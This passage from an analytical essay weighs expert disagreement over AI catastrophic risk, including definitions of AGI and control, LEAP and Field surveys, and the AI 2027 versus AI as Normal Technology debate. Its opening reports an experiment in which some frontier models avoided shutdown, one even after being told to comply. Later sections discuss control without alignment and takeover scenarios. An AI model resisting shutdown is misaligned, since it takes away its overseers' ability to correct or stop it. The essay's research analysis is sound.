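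Researchers have begun to test this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

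Thorstad doubts that this shows much about catastrophes. The task involved no serious harm, and most of the 13 models showed little sign of resisting. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply with the shutdown. Someone more worried might answer that future systems will be more capable and have stronger reasons to resist. Both can accept the same description of what the models did, so they disagree about what later systems will do. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues judged that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible", which was a rating of the evidence's strength and direction rather than a probability.

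Someone can also expect very intelligent AI without expecting it to be an agent. One of Field's respondents wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats agency, meaning autonomous action and planning, as one of several capabilities that researchers should assess. It adds that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems. That would make the prediction that future AIs will be tools wrong, even if no AI ever developed drives spontaneously.

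Some researchers see tools and agents as successive stages. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025, and gave them definitions of the main terms. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps programmers and gradually becomes able to do AI research autonomously. Participants used terms such as "intelligence explosion" in similar ways but disagreed about when one might happen and how fast it would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

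These interviews suggest that people can agree on what the terms mean and on the general direction of AI, and still disagree about timelines. They aren't independent support for the 2025 survey, though, because Field led both projects, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts and recommendations.

The reply is more persuasive about the word "control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on loss of control often doesn't define control. People usually mean the ability to constrain an AI's actions, but they could also mean humanity's control over things it cares about, such as a reliable supply of food. In that second sense, AI could disrupt society so badly that people lost control even if every system shut down on command. Two people might therefore agree about whether AI systems would shut down on command and disagree about "loss of control" only because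 they use the phrase differently. Their dispute would be verbal, but it would be about the meaning of "control" rather than "intelligence".

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experimental evidence that autonomy drove people's perception of AI harm. This supports the idea that beliefs about agency can cause concern, which Field's correlations can't show. But perceiving an AI as harmful is very different from assigning a probability to human extinction.

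### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field prefers the explanation that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Before responding to the belief statements, participants rated how well they knew four concepts from that research, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people).

Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of people who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. In the paper's table, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

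People who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers.

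The safety researchers could explain some of the pattern, since they know the concepts and are worried. They averaged 1.29 on the off-switch statement, so none of the seven can have agreed with it. About 20 to 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% of them who agreed were only three or four people. If all seven safety researchers were among those familiar with it, leaving them out would raise the figure to a little over 20%, still well below 41%. The pattern therefore probably doesn't come entirely from safety researchers, but it depends on very few people.

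Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry. Those already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some make a career of it. Social pressure could produce the same pattern. Participants told Field and colleagues that firm believers in rapid progress often leave universities for the leading AI companies, and that academics who raise the subject risk ridicule. A person's workplace could therefore affect both what they read and what they believe.

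Knowledge of the vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AIs to develop self-preservation drives, although most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the standard argument for expecting such drives.

Field ran one experiment that bears on cause and effect. Respondents read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. That counts a little against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only about 22 of the 87 remaining respondents read each passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

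A longer introduction to the arguments had more effect on a very different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

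This suggests that hearing the arguments can make newcomers more worried, at least briefly. But before the talk, people who knew more about the subject didn't give significantly higher estimates than people who knew less, although Field's explanation would predict higher ones. The audience may not be a fair test, because unworried people with no interest in AI risk had little reason to attend, and the median estimate was already around 50% before Soares spoke. There was also no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

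Some sceptics know the arguments well. Thorstad sets out the case from instrumental convergence step by step and argues that it needs further assumptions. For example, an AI might have several goals, including respecting what people want, and these could outweigh any reason to avoid being shut down. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration also discussed the arguments at length and remained unworried. Unfamiliarity can't explain these sceptics' views, though it may explain why some other researchers have never thought much about AI risk.

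## Opponents who agreed on a meaning of strong AGI

The two most widely discussed pictures of AI's future in 2025 came from groups who had debated in public and criticized each other's work at length. That November, they published a joint statement that defined "strong AGI" and set out what they agreed about. We can use the statement to test whether the term's ambiguity explained their disagreement, since they had settled on one meaning themselves.

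One group, at the AI Futures Project, includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Scott Alexander. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI agents that start doing AI research and progress from human-level programming to superhuman intelligence within about nine months. COAI's *AI 2027 vs. Reality* summarizes its two endings, a slowdown and a race that leads to a possible AI takeover. Kokotajlo introduced the scenario as highly uncertain. It implies that a catastrophe could come within a few years, but it isn't a risk estimate, because it doesn't assign a probability to either ending.

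The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two weeks later. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that if a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, people would send it straight back to its designers, long before trusting it with important decisions. They worry more about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power, which they consider serious but unlikely to be existential. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, while the AI Futures Project counts the military among the three most important users of AI. So the two works differ somewhat in scope, regardless of what each means by "intelligence".

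### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor object to diagrams that place different species, and then AI, on a single scale of intelligence. They think intelligence is poorly defined, especially for comparing species, and that the property that matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans are biologically similar to our distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because we have better knowledge and tools.

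They then stop using "intelligence" and "superintelligence" and restate the worry in two steps. Growing capabilities may give AI systems more power, and systems with enough power may escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from gaining so much power, using methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the computer-security rule of giving each program only the access it needs.

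This is very close to Chalmers's procedure. Without the suspect words, the two groups still disagree about whether people can keep very capable AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict a limit on how much AI can outperform people who use AI. In chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They think such teams are already nearly as accurate as chance allows. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

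The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes Narayanan and Kapoor as viewing superintelligence as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". They later described it in similar terms themselves, calling it "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" in a guide to their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in their newsletter of the same name.

The AI Futures Project answers the charge of incoherence with a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too. A very long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person depending on what we measure, and it is unclear how to count the weight of a hot air balloon. Still, a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly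 smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone trying to predict what Mozart would do needs to know that.

The parody shows that a vague concept can still be useful, but not that AI will ever surpass us as far as Mozart surpasses a tree shrew. To support that claim, the AI Futures Project argues that exceptional people keep outdoing earlier ones and that new methods raise performance further. In 1980, an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters, and then teams of them, did better. It would be a strange coincidence if the current human record were exactly the limit of what is possible.

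Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this argument addresses a different question from theirs. They never claimed that human performance was fixed, and they expect better data and AI tools to keep improving it. The AI Futures Project was mostly asking whether AI could beat humans as they are now, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were asking whether it could beat trained humans who have AI tools of their own.

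That confusion is about words, and stating the comparison clears it up. Will an AI working alone in 2040 forecast elections much better than a trained team using that year's best simple tools? Narayanan and Kapoor should say no, while the AI Futures Project would probably think it quite possible. So they still disagree, but by less than the original exchange suggests.

The argument over whether intelligence forms a scale seems to contribute little to the disagreement about risk. The AI Futures Project isn't sure how much its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor depends on this argument, since they agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing. Other people reject a simple scale without becoming any less worried. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, endorses Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI progresses in a line from narrow systems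 to human-level ones to superintelligence. Schneider describes "savant" systems that are superhuman at some things and far below humans at others. A savant that was superhuman at breaking into computers could be very dangerous even if it were terrible at poetry.

Separating intelligence from power also helps keep a definition from assuming the first link in Narayanan and Kapoor's chain. If achieving goals in the real world is what makes a system intelligent, a highly intelligent AI is powerful by definition, and nobody has to explain how it got its power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals, Stalin might have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter could answer that their definition averages over many environments, and Stalin's success depended on one, but the example still shows how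 easily a definition in terms of goals can treat power as intelligence.

### What the joint statement settled

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* appeared in Asterisk on 12 November 2025. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with both groups, who revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The groups wrote that different meanings of "strong AGI" had caused "substantial confusion", so they agreed to use it for something like "humans in the cloud". By this they meant AI systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

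This definition is much more demanding than the 2023 collaboration's "powerful AI" and, unlike the one in Field's survey, requires autonomy. It therefore settles part of the dispute over agency but leaves open whether the systems would have goals that conflict with ours.

Both groups accept that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that it will mostly work as a tool, that industries will adopt it gradually, and that when it automates one part of AI research, some other part will hold up progress. The AI Futures Project adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. Both groups also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in such a world their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

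The second agreement partly follows from the definition. When a machine takes over a task, people usually move to tasks that machines can't do yet. If machines learn new tasks better than top humans, people have no tasks left to move to. Anyone who accepted the definition would find it hard to call this normal.

Still, the agreement helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried. They don't expect strong AGI to arrive by 2030, but they don't claim it would be harmless if it did. However, "not normal" could mean an age of plenty as easily as a catastrophe, so we can't conclude that they would share the AI Futures Project's fears if they shared its timelines.

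These disagreements remain, even though everyone has accepted the same definition:

| | AI Futures Project | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Can a lab build strong AGI? | Yes, and current developments are early signs of it | No, it will need a feedback loop with the real world |
| When will it exist? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | No date given |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |
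| Can control work without alignment? | For weaker systems, but probably not for superhuman ones | Largely, although alignment helps |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Strong AGI, as defined, would do virtually everything as well as humans, so they can't expect it before about 2075. That is at least 40 years after the latest of the three medians. This date is only an inference, and they might allow a fair chance of an earlier one, but different senses of "strong AGI" can't explain a gap this large.

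Even the three colleagues on the other side have different medians: 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. About seven months earlier, when *AI 2027* came out, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031, so all three had moved their dates two to four years later.

The groups agree that nobody has solved alignment for current systems, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about whether other safeguards could substitute for alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

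In the original essay, though, their optimism depended partly on AI not becoming much more capable than people with AI assistance. The AI Futures Project agrees that controls might work indefinitely if that were true, but its objection concerns systems well beyond that level. Email filters protect people from ordinary criminals, but a spy agency facing a rival state also has to worry about whether its own agents are loyal. The dispute about control therefore results largely from the dispute about how capable AI can become.

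### AGI as a property of a system and its environment

The two sides still disagreed on one conceptual point after agreeing on a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor regard any notion of AGI as "a joint property of the system and its environment", so whether a machine can do most human work depends on the machine, which jobs exist, and what data and tools the machine can use.

This can change a forecast even if everyone expects the same machine. Imagine that in 2040 AI can do 95% of the kinds of job that existed in 2025. Half of all jobs in 2040 are of new kinds, such as supervising AI, and AI can do only 20% of those. Measured against the economy of 2025, AI has passed a 90% threshold. Measured against the economy of 2040, it can do

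$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 57.5\%$$

of jobs, which is nowhere near the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay predicts this kind of shift, because automation changes which tasks are economically valuable. The February 2026 poll avoided the problem by asking about the roles in the 2025 economy. The joint statement mostly avoids it too, since strong AGI would have to learn new jobs at least as well as top humans.

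However, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that nobody will develop strong AGI in a lab, for instance by making language models larger. That prediction doesn't follow from the concept of strong AGI. A chemist can make poison in a lab, even though whether a substance is poisonous depends partly on the animal that eats it. To show that labs can't produce strong AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor need evidence about how machines learn.

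AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to collect data on real roads, which they could only do safely in stages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important work to be more like driving, because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down and mistakes can have serious consequences.

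The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. The long delay with self-driving cars may therefore reflect how inefficiently those systems learned from data, and future systems could learn much more efficiently. The two sides could state this disagreement without mentioning AGI, by asking whether an AI will be able, before 2035, to learn an unfamiliar job from about as much practice as a person needs. People could test this one job at a time.

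If very capable AI has to learn through years of use in the world, outsiders will probably see it coming and have time to respond. They may not if a company can build it in secret. Both groups say that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and want governments to watch for it. But defining AGI as something that needs an environment wouldn't make a system in a lab any safer, and a system could do great harm without meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

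### The search for near-term disagreements

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held the workshop that led to the joint statement. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent the workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none, although they say they disagree "wildly" about the long run. Karger had also found that the most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament made similar short-run forecasts.

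The AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor probably disagree about more than words, even though they can't name a near-term crux, which is sometimes a sign of a purely verbal dispute. The AI Futures Project expects progress to be continuous throughout, but to speed up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Until then, its forecast looks a lot like Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on the workshop, with Larsen among the report's authors. Participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed. One model comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about computer performance. If AI makes a share $p$ of research work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

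$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI does 80% of research work 100 times as fast as people do, research speeds up by a factor of only about 4.8, because people still do the remaining 20% at the old pace. If AI does 99%, the factor is about 50. Two researchers could agree that AI does 80% of the work today and still make very different forecasts, because one expects AI to take over the last 20% soon and the other expects people to keep doing it for decades.

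The report describes other possibilities too. In an "expanding pie", people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In a "fizzle", AI automates more and more of the research, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next one. AI that excelled at AI research might also still need a lot of data and slow experiments before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing.

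Toner and colleagues conclude that new evidence may not settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away results it doesn't expect. Their example is AI's difficulty in operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress may see a sign of limited general intelligence, while others see poor software that developers will soon fix. When AI automates a growing share of tasks, sceptics can answer that those were the easy ones to describe and check. This makes the dispute hard to resolve, but it isn't a dispute about the meaning of words, since the two sides can describe the evidence in the same way and still make different predictions.

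### How the shared predictions fared in 2026

The joint statement's predictions are not a very demanding test, because they could not easily turn out wrong. The two groups thought it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on all the benchmarks that leading companies were then reporting. They also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

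The statement was firmer about autonomy. Both groups wrote that AI wouldn't be able to operate by itself for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that Google hadn't released the agents' code and that its "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. But they also saw mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. That evidence counts somewhat against the prediction, though it's limited to those tasks.

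They also all expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Whether mathematics counts as science matters for this prediction, because an AI could find a proof using only a computer.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better defence of the prediction against AI-found theorems than saying that mathematics isn't science, which would be a dispute about a word. They expected the main bottleneck to be real-world experiments, and a proof doesn't need any. Mathematical results are therefore weaker evidence against their view than an AI that developed and tested a new drug by itself would be. Still, the prediction they signed makes no exception for mathematics. The AI Futures Project said it agreed with this group of expectations "only barely", so any early failure of the prediction should count at least slightly in the Project's favour.

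Narayanan and Kapoor had also warned in their guide that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, because they predict slow effects on society even if capabilities advance quickly. That is consistent, but it means the most dramatic news about AI can hardly count against them. They name one exception, admitting that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

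Evidence on that point was mixed in the first half of 2026. In February, the AI Futures Project judged that progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. The blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the project's own estimate, AI was providing only 17% of the predicted boost to research, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. But the leading companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction. Each side could find support in these numbers, much as Toner and colleagues had expected.

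The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slightly shortened its timelines. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. People can make that forecast without any view about what intelligence is.

Later exchanges have mostly been about policy. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the normal-technology essay but asked what would happen if it was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not their separate argument about danger. Businesses adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise their work around it, which attackers don't have to do. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares. Someone can therefore agree with them about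 AI's economic effects and still be much more worried about catastrophe. Another critique that month, *AI is not normal technology*, overlapped heavily with the AI Futures Project's reply, although its author hadn't read that reply before posting.

The two groups had also promised to develop metrics that would help tell their two futures apart. Kapoor and Narayanan have since launched CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, realistic tasks and reports how they do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) has 18 authors, including two organisers of the CSET workshop. None of them wrote *AI 2027*, so this isn't the joint project the statement described.

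### Why nobody can calculate the gap

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability of catastrophe. They think AI risk has neither a useful set of similar past events, like the accidents car insurers count, nor a precise model, like the one poker players use to calculate odds. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which varies "often by orders of magnitude".

Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor don't class nuclear war as speculative, because they don't expect more observations to tell us whether it will happen.

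The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war depend on judgment too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project accepts that AI is harder to forecast but thinks the difference is one of degree. It adds that great uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if we were safe, as many people did in the first weeks of COVID-19.

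The project seems right that the difference is one of degree. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers have weak foundations. In the 2023 collaboration, for example, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 167.

Because of their refusal, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from timelines and how much from different views of what strong AGI would do once it arrived. Surveys of risk estimates have the same problem with anyone who shares their view, since that person must either leave the question blank or write down a number they don't believe. The problem also applies to the 2023 sceptics, who never gave their estimates for superintelligence.

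## Risk forecasts under fixed descriptions of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

People may disagree about the danger from AI because they expect different machines to be built, or because they expect the same machines to behave differently. Researchers can separate the two by describing what AI will be able to do in a particular year and asking forecasters to assume the description comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 with a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Narayanan, who won't give a probability of catastrophe, co-wrote the paper that introduced the panel.

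*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts of the kind policymakers would be likely to consult. It has similar numbers of computer scientists, economists and people from industry, and a larger group from policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The institute surveys them every month and asks for written reasons as well as numbers.

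The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far less than participants spent on the 2023 collaboration. But the institute didn't choose panelists based on how worried they were about AI, so their answers are a better guide to what experts in general think.

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. If each profession had its own idea of intelligence, and that idea shaped its forecasts, we would expect some differences. This is only weak evidence against Mitchell's hypothesis, because Mitchell contrasted AI researchers with people who study human and animal minds, and the latter aren't one of the panel's four groups.

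### Describing AI by what it can do

The institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each is a list of concrete abilities, with no definition of intelligence. An ability counts if some AI system has it, even if nobody uses the system. The system must be about as reliable as people who did the same work professionally in 2025, and the computing must cost no more than their salary. The slow and rapid scenarios differ like this:

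| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting by people | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Years of research done in days or weeks, and new cancer cures developed independently |
| Software | About half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Better than any human engineer |
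| Physical work | Home robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help | As good as the best humans, or better |

The moderate scenario lies between them.

This is close to what Chalmers recommends, since forecasters can imagine the machine without deciding whether it counts as intelligent or as AGI. But the descriptions leave some of the machine's behavior unspecified. An AI that develops cancer cures independently must be able to work alone for a long time, but it may or may not resist being shut down. So people who accept the rapid scenario can still disagree about whether such an AI would pursue its own goals.

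### The panel's definition of AGI

The institute does use the term "AGI" in some of its questions. In the panel's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
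2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

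These years are easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Suppose one person held all the median expert's views. That person's probability of AGI by 2050 would be

$$0.80 \times 50\% = 40\%$$

The unconditional probability of AGI would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (50/80). The experts gave a conditional probability of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those dates puts the unconditional 50% point at about 2057. This makes 2050 about seven years too early as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

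The announcement also contains two different definitions of AGI. A footnote describes it as a commercial system that outperforms the best human at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile, as the full definition in the question requires, and the footnote leaves out that definition's limit on cost. The forecasts presumably reflect the full definition, but a reader who relied on the footnote would have a more capable machine in mind.

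The full definition of AGI excludes physical work, which AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence includes. It also allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker, whereas AI Impacts requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. The two surveys' dates therefore describe different events, even though people could quote both as expert forecasts of AGI.

The 80% is a forecast of what people will say, as with the tournament's question about Bostrom. A panelist who expected the machines but doubted that colleagues would recognise them as AGI should have given a lower figure. But experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answers, so differences over when AGI will arrive can't explain much of the disagreement between the two groups on this panel, though they could explain much of the disagreement between individuals.

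### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the risks. The institute defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and asked how likely AI was to cause one directly. It asked the question with no scenario specified, then on the assumption that progress by 2030 would be slow, and again on the assumption that it would be rapid. The conditional medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, and the unconditional ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

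| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median risk is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for both 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Risk estimates therefore depend heavily on which machines people expect. If two experts accepted the median forecast for each scenario, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, they would put the risk for this century at 2% and 10% respectively.

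However, a fivefold difference is much smaller than the disagreements that need explaining. A forecaster who puts the risk at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in ten differ by a factor of 100. If both agreed with the median expert about the risk in each scenario, disagreement about which scenario was coming couldn't produce a gap near that size. At least one of them must think the same machines would be much more dangerous, or much safer, than the median expert does.

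The scenarios only describe AI in 2030, and slow progress until then doesn't rule out extremely capable AI in 2050. The 2% by 2100 therefore probably includes some risk from machines far beyond the slow scenario. Comparing a century in which AI never becomes more than an assistant with one in which it surpasses the best humans might show a larger effect. The rapid scenario also brings capable AI sooner, so capability and timing both contribute to the fivefold difference.

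If two experts give different probabilities under the rapid scenario, the reason can't be that one is imagining a slightly better chatbot and the other a machine that outperforms every scientist. They might still interpret parts of the description differently, or expect different progress after 2030. The size of the remaining disagreement would therefore directly test how much a clear description reduces disagreement. But the institute's summary gives only the median expert's forecasts for each scenario, so it doesn't show how far apart individual experts were or what superforecasters thought.

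### The forecasters' reasons

Optimists and pessimists both said rapid progress would be more dangerous mainly because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether early disasters would lead to protective rules in time. That disagreement is about how people would respond to AI, so a more precise description of the AI wouldn't settle it.

The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, about 30 times the 2% for a global catastrophe by then. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, so superforecasters are at least as worried as experts about some kinds of harm from AI. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

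The word "caused" was also open to interpretation. The institute asked panelists how likely a global catastrophe from any source was, and calculated what share of that risk each person attributed to AI. The median share was about 30% under slow progress and 67% under rapid progress. Panelists who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

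Part of this dispute could be over what words mean. As in the 2022 tournament, two forecasters with identical views about intelligence could agree that AI had helped someone design a deadly virus and still disagree about whether AI had caused the deaths "directly".

The panel's forecasts suggest that experts thought rapid AI progress would add new danger. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves 5 percentage points for everything else. With no scenario assumed, the figures were 10% and 5%, which also leaves 5. Under slow progress, an AI risk of 2% that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of nearly 7%, which leaves almost 5. If experts had mostly been relabelling other disasters as AI disasters, the remainder should have been smaller under faster progress. This check is rough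 because it subtracts and divides medians.

Rapid progress raised some forecasts proportionally more than others. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, about 50% more. Panelists seem to think better AI would make ordinary harms somewhat worse and the most extreme ones several times as likely.

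In September 2026, the institute was still using the May and June results for the panel's view of catastrophic risk, which put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. On 10 September, the median forecast of four leading AI models on the institute's dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, was 12.3%. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. All four had received the same question, so here too the forecasts differed under a shared definition, in this case fivefold.

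The dashboard also specifies AI capability with a score instead of a description. The institute asks each model to predict the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months later, then to forecast the risk if the score is higher or lower than expected. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. A score is much less ambiguous than a written description, but forecasters still have to work out what an AI with that score could do.

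### Criticism of the scenarios

In the institute's original report, Murphy and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this percentage isn't the same as the probability of the scenario.

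We can adapt titotal's example. A forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% to choose it anyway. The expected share of the panel is then

$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%$$

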